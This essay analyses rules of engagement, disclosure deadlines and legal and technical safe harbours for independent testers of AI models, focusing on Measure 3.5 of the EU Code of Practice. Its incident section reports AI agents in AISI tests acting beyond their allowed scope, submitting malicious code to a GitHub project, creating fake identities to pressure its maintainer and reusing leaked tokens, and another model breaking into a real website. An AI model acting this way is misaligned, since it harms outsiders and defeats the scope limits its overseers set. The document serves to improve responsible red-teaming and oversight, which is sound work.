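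The definition comes from NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. One of its main examples is the penetration test, in which an organisation has testers attack its own network to find weaknesses. The organisation's policies usually prohibit such attacks, so the testers need written permission. Under the guide, the parties should agree on the scope, who may test, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data, and what to do if the testers cause or discover an incident.

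Many of the rules for security testing carry over to AI models. Security testers list the network addresses they may attack and those they must leave alone, and an AI assessor can do the same with model versions and accounts. NIST recommends recording every test with its time, tool and commands, partly so that testers can answer accusations that they caused an outage. It also recommends that the parties decide in advance who can stop a test and who can restart it.

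NIST suggests that testers identify the machines they will attack from, so that staff can tell a test from a real attack. An AI provider could likewise exempt an assessor's account from automatic bans, but it would then know which requests came from the assessor. NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten their settings during a test. An assessor can guard against similar changes by the provider by repeating some harmless questions from an ordinary account.

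Penetration testing and independent assessment of AI models differ most in who reads the results. A penetration tester reports to the organisation under test, often under a non-disclosure agreement. An independent assessor usually wants to inform the public as well, so the rules on publication matter much more.

### Why a flaw in a model is different

A software company can usually fix a flaw by correcting the faulty code, which protects customers once they install the update. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so the provider can either retrain it, which takes time and may change other behaviour, or add a filter that recognises the reported prompt, which a reworded prompt may get past. If the weights are public, the provider can't recall the copies. The usual reason for keeping a flaw secret is to give the company time to fix it, and that reason is weaker when no fix is coming.

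A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, since companies train their models in similar ways. If the assessor tells only that company and publishes six weeks later, the others get no warning.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more infectious is just as dangerous after the provider has fixed the model, whereas instructions for attacking a program lose most of their value once everybody has updated the program.

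*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Assessors would follow rules of engagement and submit standardised reports, to help providers reproduce flaws and decide which are urgent. Providers would run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, but with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers. The broad scope matters because flaws such as dangerous medical advice are not security holes in the usual sense. Shared infrastructure would send each report to other organisations the flaw might affect.

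Standard reports seem especially useful for AI because some failures are rare. A provider that tries the prompt five times without seeing the failure could dismiss a report that doesn't include how often the assessor saw it. Sharing reports would help with flaws that affect several models, but it would also make dangerous findings harder to contain, so the shared version should probably leave out the hazardous text.

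Measure 3.5 has no such coordination. Each signatory writes its own disclosure procedure, so an assessor who finds one flaw in four companies' models may face four procedures and four deadlines.

### The five conditions in Measure 3.5

Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against assessors who meet the conditions. The word "intentionally" appears in the conditions on availability, user data and public safety, but not in those on threats and disclosure.

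#### Availability

Assessors must not "intentionally disrupt model availability through the testing, unless expressly permitted", according to the *Code of Practice*. An assessor needs the provider's permission to flood the service to see when it fails, but does not break this condition by accidentally slowing the service for customers while sending 300,000 requests a day.

The outcome is less clear if the provider reports a slowdown and the assessor carries on. Lawyers in many countries treat a result as intended if the person knew it was practically certain, so the assessor would be unwise to rely on the defence that they had another purpose. NIST recommends running tests that are likely to cause an outage on a system that isn't in live use.

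#### User data

Assessors must not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they get access to such data, they must collect only what is necessary, not spread it, and delete it as soon as legally feasible.

The word "intentionally" excuses accidental access, but it doesn't apply to the duties that follow. An assessor who receives a stranger's conversation by accident and then carelessly publishes it in a dataset has broken the condition. The reference to EU law also means some deliberate access is acceptable, for example when volunteers have validly agreed to let the assessor use their own conversations.

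#### Public safety

Assessors must not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public. The word "intentionally" is ambiguous, because it could mean only that they chose the activity, or also that they knew it was dangerous.

Suppose an assessor lets an agent practise hacking with an open internet connection, believing that the agent will stay inside a simulated network. If the activity turns out to be dangerous, the assessor breaks the condition on the stricter reading, because it chose the activity, but not on the more lenient one, because it didn't know the activity was dangerous. The lenient reading makes more sense, since hardly anyone uses a model by accident and the word would excuse almost nothing on the stricter reading.

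The lenient reading excuses even serious carelessness. A provider that wants more protection has to ask for specific precautions when it grants access, which Measure 3.5 allows by letting signatories set security measures.

#### Threats

Assessors must not intentionally use their findings to threaten the signatory, users or other companies in the value chain, such as those that build apps on the model. Disclosure under pre-agreed policies and timelines doesn't count as coercion, so an assessor can tell a signatory "We will publish on 14 December under your policy", but "Pay us or we publish" would clearly break the condition.

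An assessor might also offer to delay publication in return for more access. The assessor may need that access to check whether a fix works, but the offer could look like a threat. It is better to agree on access for retesting before the test starts.

#### Disclosure

Assessors must follow the signatory's public procedure for responsible disclosure. The procedure may not let the signatory delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary.

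This condition has no exception for accidents. If a co-author uploads the paper a week early by mistake, the assessor has not followed the procedure and may lose its protection. An accidental leak can do as much damage as a deliberate one, so the condition has some logic, but it is harsh on assessors who make a small mistake. If the signatory never published a procedure, however, the assessor can hardly have broken it.

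### What OpenAI asks of assessors

OpenAI's contract excerpts from November 2025 concerned tests before release and required written approval before publication. OpenAI counted the outputs of "non-public models" as confidential, and these models included versions and snapshots that it had not released to the general public by the planned publication date. A model leaves this category when it is released, but a helpful-only version normally never is. Under these terms, an assessor could write fairly freely about the refusals that customers see but would need approval to publish what the model can do without them. Measure 3.5 provides for access to both versions and limits the delay for findings on either, so a signatory could hardly apply the 2025 wording to access it grants under the Code.

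In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Assessors could publish independent tests of the deployed model without approval, but they needed approval to publish results from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

OpenAI has since relaxed its position. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document the company published on 22 September, which sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. Companies would get time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and could request redactions. This is an improvement for assessors because they can refuse a request, whereas a contract that requires the company's approval lets the company block publication.

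Much of the document concerns safety claims, which OpenAI defines as specific assertions about a model that bear on its safety and can be tested with evidence. Each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its own teams kept to the conditions. It also wants them to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks, and how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running programs).

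Precise claims make it easier to write good rules. If a company claims that its filters prevent novices from getting help with a pathogen, the assessor knows which version to test and what would count as a failure. But a company that selects the claims may leave out the subject that most worries outsiders. OpenAI says it wants assessors to "identify risks we may have missed", so assessors should have the same right to publish findings outside the four areas as within them. Tests of sandboxes need explicit written permission of the kind NIST describes, because they may involve attacks on the provider's infrastructure.

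In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also lists what assessors should disclose, including the system they tested, its tools and surrounding software, how they drew out its abilities, the resources they had, and how they checked the results. Readers need all of this to interpret a score, so a provider shouldn't be able to remove it as confidential.

### An agent reaches a stranger's server

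In July 2026, AISI tasked AI agents with breaking into simulated networks. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

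In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions did name the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. But AISI doesn't think this error fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

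Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had a simpler accident. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise.

Neither the assessors nor the providers could have authorised these actions. NIST's guide says that when part of a system is on somebody else's network, its owner usually has to consent in writing as well. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

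If an assessor with access under Measure 3.5 had run the same tests, neither accident would have broken the public-safety condition on the lenient reading of "intentionally". AISI deliberately opened the internet connection but didn't intend the attacks, and Irregular intended neither. But the Code's promise binds only the signatory, so the website's owner could still sue and GitHub could still close the accounts. An assessor that repeated AISI's set-up today would also find it much harder to argue that it didn't know the risk.

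Instructions alone are not enough to prevent this, because an agent may continue when something is unclear, whereas a human tester can ask. AISI now plans finer controls on internet access in its cyber ranges, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. Blocking the internet completely would be safer but would make the test less like a real attack. A reasonable compromise is to let agents download tools from an approved list of addresses and reach nothing else.

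The incident also affected the quality of the evidence, because estimating a failure rate requires independent runs and some of these runs shared material. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, on 28 July. OpenAI says it heard from AISI six days later, on 3 August. AISI also notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees on scope, stop conditions and incident notification with outside testers.

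### Private data turns up by accident

Suppose an assessor asks a model to continue a harmless sentence and gets what looks like a real person's medical letter. The access is excused because the assessor didn't obtain the letter "intentionally". The assessor may keep what it needs to report the problem, such as the prompt, the time and a copy with the identifying details blacked out.

If the assessor runs the same prompt another 1,000 times to measure how often this happens, it is seeking the data on purpose and needs a legal basis for doing so. Reporting the prompt and letting the provider do the counting would be safer, although the assessor would then depend on the provider's figures. When a test might expose sensitive personal information, NIST recommends using false data on a system that isn't in live use. An assessor could similarly ask the provider to plant invented letters in a test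 version and measure how often the model reveals them.

The condition is also too narrow because it covers only "user data". The letter may have come from the model's training data, and the person it concerns may never have used the product. Data protection law can still apply, so good rules would cover personal data from any source.

### A test produces dangerous biological detail

An assessor with a helpful-only version may get an answer that would help someone make a biological weapon. Obtaining the answer shouldn't by itself break the public-safety condition, since Measure 3.5 grants access to this version so that assessors can test for such risks. Following the instructions in a laboratory or sending them to a mailing list could break it.

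The assessor rarely needs the model's whole answer, because once an expert can tell that the model has helped correctly with a difficult step, more detail adds danger but little evidence. The assessor can also publish a score without the answer itself. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help people with different levels of experience. OpenAI described the exercise in the documents it published with the models.

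Waiting doesn't make such text safe to publish. Assessors who released a complete recipe once the disclosure period ended might satisfy the disclosure condition, but would probably break the one on public safety. Assessors should also be careful about what they send to the provider. A prompt, a score and a short description are usually enough to reproduce the problem, and leaving out the dangerous text means fewer copies of it exist.

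### When the assessor may publish

Suppose an assessor reports a jailbreak to a signatory on Monday 2 November 2026. If the count starts the next day and includes weekday holidays, the 30 business days end on Monday 14 December, and the assessor may publish from about then. If an American provider excluded Veterans Day and Thanksgiving, the period would end on 16 December. Under the 60-day notice period proposed in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the assessor would have waited until 1 January 2027.

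The Code sets only the start and the latest normal end. The two sides could agree on the steps between them:

| Date | Business days since the report | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 0 | The assessor sends the report and the provider confirms that it has arrived |
| 16 November | 10 | The provider says whether it can reproduce the flaw |
| 30 November | 20 | The provider asks for any redactions or extra time, with reasons |
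| 7 December | 25 | The assessor replies and sends the final text |
| 14 December | 30 | The assessor may publish |

The limit is the longest a provider can delay publication, and the provider can let assessors publish at once. A provider can't block publication by never replying. The assessor should report each finding as soon as it is solid, because each has its own deadline. If it reported a second flaw on 23 November and wanted to publish both together, it might have to wait until 4 January.

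Thirty business days is short by the standards of software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives companies 90 days. The shorter period seems reasonable for a model that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can change a filter for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install an update. Six weeks may not be enough if the flaw requires retraining, but new models appear so quickly that, after a longer wait, the findings may be out of date by the time anybody reads them.

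#### The exception and who judges it

The *Code of Practice* allows a signatory to delay publication for longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publishing the findings would make the systemic risk materially worse. This is only an example, so a signatory could give other reasons. The exception also sets no maximum length for the delay.

Measure 3.5 doesn't specify who decides whether the exception applies. The provider probably decides first, since it writes and runs the procedure. An assessor who disagrees can publish anyway, but risks losing the Code's protection if the provider turns out to be right. The AI Office could review the dispute when it supervises the provider, but Measure 3.5 gives the assessor no way to get a ruling before the deadline. This is a serious weakness, because the provider has an interest in delaying embarrassing findings and may sincerely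 come to believe they are dangerous.

If the provider asks on 30 November for eight more weeks to retrain a filter, it should be able to explain what publication would let an attacker do, what will change during those weeks, and which passages cause the problem. If the assessor has found a prompt that reliably gets weapons advice from a model with millions of users, it is easy to justify delaying publication of the prompt itself. It is much harder to justify delaying disclosure that such a prompt exists and that the provider has known about it since 2 November, because this information gives attackers little help and lets customers and regulators ask questions.

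The request for a delay is also weaker if waiting won't fix the flaw, as when the weights are public and the provider can't fix the copies people have downloaded. Another eight weeks may give other companies time to prepare, but the assessor should still publish its conclusions on time and leave out the prompt for as long as it remains dangerous.

Both sides would benefit from naming a judge to settle disputes before the test begins. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear escalation mechanisms for assessors who work inside companies, and the same idea suits tests of released models. The judge could be a security expert both sides accept, with a few days to decide. While part of a report stays secret, the assessor should be able to tell readers that it is being withheld, as Apollo Research can under its agreement with OpenAI.

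### Rules for a hypothetical test

Suppose a university group gets access under Measure 3.5 to test whether a model can break into company networks or help with a pathogen, and whether its filters would stop a customer from getting that help. The group and the provider could agree on the following rules.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Scope:** The group may test the public model and the version with the fewest mitigations from listed accounts, and may try to defeat refusals and filters. It may not attack the provider's other systems. | Ordinary terms often prohibit these tests, so a general permission to "do research" would leave room for dispute. |
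| **Volume:** The group may send 300,000 requests a day and pauses if the provider reports a slowdown. | An agreed number avoids arguments about intentions. This one is enough for 30,000 long agent tasks in 20 days. |
| **Other people's systems:** Agents can reach only approved addresses, and their instructions state the same limits. Simulated targets have names ending in .test, which nobody can register. | Outsiders have not consented, and a technical block works even if an agent misreads its instructions. |
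| **Stopping:** Live monitoring halts any run that leaves the scope. Both sides must approve a restart, and the provider answers within two business days. | AISI's general monitoring noticed the activity only after the fact. The time limit prevents the provider from ending the test by not answering. |
| **Incidents:** The group tells the provider and any affected outsider within 24 hours of confirming an incident. | Outsiders may need to change passwords or remove malicious code quickly. |
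| **Personal data:** The group stops using the prompt, keeps only a redacted record and deletes the rest as soon as the law allows. | Repeating the prompt could turn accidental access into deliberate access. |
| **Dangerous text:** The group stops once an expert can score the answer. It encrypts the text and never publishes it. | The score supports the conclusion, and the text stays dangerous after a fix. |
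| **Flaw reports:** Each report gives the version, settings, dates and number of attempts. The group may warn other providers whose models have the same flaw. | The provider needs these details to reproduce a rare failure, and other providers need time to respond too. |
| **Publication:** The group may publish 30 business days after it sends a report. The provider may comment and request redactions, but has no veto. | The provider gets time to respond without controlling the conclusions. |
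| **Extra time:** The provider may ask once, in writing, naming the passage, the danger and an end date. A reviewer whom both sides chose beforehand decides within five business days, and the group may publish the rest on time. | The Code names no judge and sets no maximum for an extension. |
| **Limits of the test:** The group may always publish what access it had, what the provider refused and where it removed text. | Readers can't judge a negative result without knowing what the group was unable to test. |

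## Protection from lawsuits and account bans

An assessor who follows every rule of engagement could still face a lawsuit or an account ban from the provider. A legal safe harbour is the provider's promise not to sue over the testing or the published findings, and a technical safe harbour is its promise not to suspend the assessor's account or otherwise cut off access.

Assessors need protection from both lawsuits and account bans. If a provider's monitoring system closes a university group's accounts on the eighth day of a 20-day test, a promise not to sue doesn't help the group finish. Even if the accounts stay open, the provider's lawyers might write to the university when the paper comes out, and the university may withdraw the paper rather than pay for a defence.

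### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the argument for promising assessors protection from both lawsuits and account bans. The terms of service forbid much of what testing requires, make no clear exception for research, and let the provider close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

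According to the paper, the risk of lawsuits and account bans changes what researchers study. Many wait for somebody else to go first, pick milder attacks than they otherwise would, or share results only with close contacts. Much of the work goes into models such as Llama 2, which researchers can run on their own computers without risking suspension. The evidence is informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protection they propose. But the sample leaves out people who gave up on such research, so it could also understate the problem.

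Providers' own research programmes don't solve the problem of lawsuits and account bans, because the provider chooses whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report that some programmes never tell applicants they have been rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped. A provider could therefore reject its critics without telling them.

The paper also compared seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. The safe harbours it found mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a summary by the same authors, names Cohere and OpenAI as exceptions. OpenAI had extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone who had acted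 in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process for suspended accounts.

An open letter with the same two requests and more than 100 signatures came out alongside the paper. Its effect on companies seems to have been modest. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

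The terms were not much more permissive by that November, when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues collected those of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching guardrails, and the researchers conclude that this would prohibit research on how easily users can breach them. OpenAI also required its approval for national-security uses, but the researchers found no direct way to request it. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. This would remove the contradiction in the terms, but wouldn't by itself stop an automated system from closing an account.

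### Documented cases

Few cases are public. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They give no totals and withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which cost Southen hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money.

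Warnings can discourage research too. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was emailing users who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning and threatening to cut off their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI, complained that the warning got in the way of safety research.

Legal threats are rarer still. The 2024 paper's example from generative AI is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, so this is weak evidence that it would sue a safety researcher. There seems to be no public case of a leading AI provider suing an outside assessor for testing its model.

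The fear could be reasonable even though there are few cases. Suspended researchers may keep quiet in the hope of getting their accounts back, and researchers who avoid risky subjects don't get suspended. Social media companies have gone further than suspending accounts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but by then more than 100 researchers had reportedly stopped studying X, partly for fear of being sued. Still, the record suggests that an assessor is much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

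### What the law allows

#### American computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The law probably does not cover jailbreaking a model through a valid account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. An assessor who types a forbidden question into their own account is probably only using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

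A ban can weaken this defence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough alone for liability under the Act. But it found Power Ventures liable because the company kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop. A suspended assessor who returns through a new account takes a similar risk, so a technical safe harbour that prevents suspensions also provides some legal protection.

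In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as testing solely to investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", done in a way designed to avoid harm. This fits an assessor who shows that a chatbot leaks other customers' data, but it fits less clearly when the chatbot gives racist advice or helps make a poison, because these aren't security flaws in the usual sense. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a provider could still sue.

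A provider would probably find it easier to sue for breach of contract, since the assessor has accepted the terms of service and then broken them. The provider would normally have to prove a loss to recover much money. But answering even a weak claim can be expensive, especially abroad. Davidson and colleagues note that xAI's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas, and DeepSeek's in Hangzhou.

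#### The copyright rule on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is copyrighted, so a provider might argue that a jailbreak circumvents such a measure. Security researchers already had an exemption, and a 2023 petition asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

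The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions every three years, refused this one in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't change. The Office seems right about account bans, since a provider doesn't need copyright law to close an account. The refusal did not establish that jailbreaking a model is illegal, so that question remains open at least until the next round in 2027.

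#### The EU and the UK

EU law is somewhat more favourable to assessors. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentional access without right, where the person infringes a security measure. Under its recitals, breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorised. An assessor who only asks questions that the terms forbid should therefore be fairly safe from prosecution. It is less clear whether an assessor who jailbreaks a model is safe, because a prosecutor could call the model's refusals or filters a security measure. The directive leaves the details to national law, and it doesn't stop a provider from suing for breach of contract.

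The British Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament passed it without a defence for research in the public interest. Whether access is authorised depends on the consent of whoever controls the computer, so terms that forbid a certain kind of testing may matter more in Britain than they do under *Van Buren*. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for security researchers. A defence limited to security flaws would leave AI assessors with the same difficulty as the Justice Department's policy does.

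In all these places, the provider's permission removes most of the uncertainty because it authorises the access and waives the relevant terms. But it can't make everything legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that generating some images is a crime in certain jurisdictions whatever the purpose, and that only governments can protect researchers from criminal liability.

### What providers promise in 2026

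OpenAI has published one of the broader promises of protection. In July 2024, its bug-bounty rules put jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers "strictly out of scope" for rewards, but offered safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed the policy. Researchers had to keep flaws confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems. It pays for reports of problems such as agents that outsiders can reliably hijack and ways to evade account bans, but not for jailbreaks. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but only through a private programme. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the rules of the security bounty with some additions, so the safe harbour probably applies to it too.

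Anthropic promises less to people it has not selected. Its bounty policy of 7 May 2026 rules out legal action against anyone who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to find and disclose flaws under the policy. The policy covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, although it invites people to report them by email. Its safe harbour does not mention account bans, so anyone who sends such a report tells Anthropic that they have probably broken its terms, without a clear promise that it won't suspend them. A cautious university lawyer would want that promise in writing, even though it would be odd for Anthropic to punish people for reports it asked for.

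Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers the model's safeguards. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so it suits those who want to help fix a flaw better than those who want to tell the public about it. Google's bug bounty for AI products, which opened in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks.

A company that wants to promise more can adopt the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which HackerOne (2026) launched on 20 January. The company then waives any terms that would interfere with good-faith research on its own systems. It promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical measures, and to make the researcher's good faith known if somebody else sues. The statement's definition of good faith covers research into any "unintended outcome", so tests for bias or dangerous advice qualify.

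This text would remove most of the legal uncertainty described above, but it does not explicitly rule out suspensions. An assessor could argue that a company that has waived its terms can't ban people for breaking them. The company might answer that it can close an account for other reasons, or that its monitoring system suspended the account before anyone knew the prompts were research.

### The Code's promise not to retaliate

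The promise in Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* covers both lawsuits and account bans, since it rules out "any legal or technical retaliation" against assessors who meet the conditions on conduct. As written, this is more protection than OpenAI or Anthropic offers the public.

The Code does not define retaliation. Suing assessors or closing their accounts because they published an unwelcome paper would clearly count. Moving assessors to a stricter version of the model without telling them should count as technical retaliation too, since it would spoil any further tests. Automatic suspensions are harder to classify, because a test prompt about nerve agents can trigger one without anyone intending to punish the assessor. Keeping the account closed after learning that it belongs to an assessor would look much more like retaliation.

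The promise probably does not cover some punishments. The second draft proposed protection from "legal or financial" consequences, and the final text replaced "financial" with "technical". A signatory that stopped paying a critical assessor, or excluded it from the next pre-release test, could argue that it had taken no legal or technical action. Assessors that depend on early access to new models may fear exclusion most.

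#### Whom the promise covers

The promise most likely covers only assessors whom the signatory has admitted. It refers to "the independent external evaluators", and the preceding paragraphs describe how signatories select such evaluators and give them access. A researcher with an ordinary account could argue that the promise covers them too, because the glossary defines independent evaluators by their independence from the signatory, not by whether the signatory has admitted them. The purpose of the measure gives this broader reading some support, since it lists work with independent researchers as one way to monitor a model after release. But a signatory could answer that the condition on public safety forbids evaluators to misuse "their access", which fits people the signatory has given access to.

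On the narrower reading, the Code does not protect a researcher whom the signatory rejected or who never applied. That researcher has only the ordinary terms of service and any protection the provider's bug bounty promises. The signatory also decides how many assessors to admit, and so how many people the Code protects. Leaving other researchers unprotected is a serious gap, because ordinary account holders do much of the work on jailbreaks and are the people providers are most likely to mistake for attackers.

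#### Whether an assessor could enforce it

An assessor probably couldn't enforce the promise in court by relying on the Code alone, because the Code is voluntary and assessors aren't parties to it. Assessors can report retaliation to the AI Office, which can take it into account when supervising the provider. But the Act gives the formal right to complain to the Office about general-purpose models to companies that build products on them, not to assessors.

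An admitted assessor could still use the promise as a defence, because a signatory that sued it for unauthorised access would have to explain why it had publicly promised not to. It would be safer to repeat the promise in the access agreement, as a term the assessor can enforce. The agreement could also cover what the Code leaves out, such as how quickly the provider must restore an account and whether the assessor gets extra time to make up for the days lost.

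### Protection that depends on conduct

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour that would protect auditors and good-faith researchers from legal claims and loss of access. It would apply to testing under disclosed rules of engagement, and anyone claiming its protection would have to show that they had met the conditions. Disputes could be settled afterwards.

The proposed protection differs from one that depends on a company's "sole determination". Suppose an assessor publishes an embarrassing result and the company decides that the work was not in good faith. Under Anthropic's bounty policy, that decision ends the protection. Under the proposal, the assessor could produce logs of every test and argue that the conduct met the published conditions. But the proposal does not specify who would decide whether it did. It suggests that the conditions could draw on best practices from a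 future oversight body for AI auditors. Until such a body exists, the parties would have to choose a judge themselves or go to court.

The proposal rejects blanket immunity, partly because of what it calls a liability gap. Suppose an auditor carelessly certifies that a filter works, and customers who relied on the report are harmed. If the safe harbour protected the auditor from every claim, and the provider could escape blame by pointing to the audit, the customers might have nobody to sue. But auditors usually have much less money than the companies they examine, and without any protection they might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear that a company would sue over a report that lowered its share price. A sensible compromise is to protect honest testing and publication from claims by the provider, but leave auditors liable to others for careless work.

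*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that, even without legislation, providers can already publish explicit permission to test, open reporting channels for many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate. The table compares the paper's proposal with the other arrangements.

| | Lawsuits by the provider | Account bans | Who is protected | Who judges the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Ruled out | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, with appeals and reinstatement | Anyone doing good-faith research under the rules | Not the provider alone |
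| HackerOne's text | Ruled out | Not mentioned | Good-faith researchers who report to a company that adopts it | Not specified |
| Anthropic's bounty policy | Ruled out | Not mentioned | People looking for security flaws | Anthropic |
| Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* | Ruled out as retaliation | Ruled out as retaliation | Probably only admitted assessors | Not specified |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*'s proposal | Ruled out for good-faith testing | Ruled out for legitimate testing | Auditors and researchers who follow best practices | Decided after the event, by an unnamed judge |

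### Attackers who claim to be researchers

If researchers get special treatment, attackers will claim to be researchers. Supporters of safe harbours reply that the claim wouldn't help an attacker, because protection depends on conduct. Someone who claims to be a researcher but gets malware from a model and uses it to rob a company has broken the conditions for protection.

This reply is convincing for lawsuits. A court judges after the fact, when it can see whether the person reported the flaw or exploited it. A provider that promised not to sue good-faith researchers could still sue someone who exploited a flaw.

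The reply is much weaker for account bans, because the provider has to act before it knows who sent the prompts or what the sender will do with the answers. Suppose 10,000 attackers and 200 researchers unknown to the provider send it similar prompts about weapons. If all the researchers and 5% of the attackers say they are researchers, the provider gets 200 true claims and 500 false ones, so 29% of the claims are true. Once attackers learn that the claim keeps accounts open, nearly all of them will make it, and the share of true claims will fall to about 2%.

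A large provider cannot investigate every case before it acts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. An earlier edition of the page recorded 1.45 million for the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed. This shows that the company makes a substantial number of mistakes and corrects some of them, but the figures do not show how many of these users were researchers or how long they waited.

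The most practical approach is for the provider to decide separately whether to stop the traffic and whether to punish the sender. The provider could pause a suspicious account at once, then let the owner explain and document the work. If the conduct met the conditions, the provider would restore the account. Longpre and colleagues propose a similar approach, with a transparent appeals process that outsiders would ideally review. They accept that a technical safe harbour needs some review, either before access or after a suspension.

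If an appeal takes 10 business days, an assessor with 20 business days of access loses half of the testing time, even if the appeal succeeds. To keep its promise in practice, a provider should set a short deadline for deciding appeals and extend the assessor's access by the days lost.

How readily a provider should suspend an account also depends on the subject being tested. Working instructions for a pathogen can't be taken back once an attacker has them, so it is reasonable to suspend the account first and investigate afterwards. Testing for racist answers or copied film stills creates no such emergency, so the provider could write to the account holder and wait a few days for a reply before suspending the account. This would have spared Southen most of the trouble with Midjourney.

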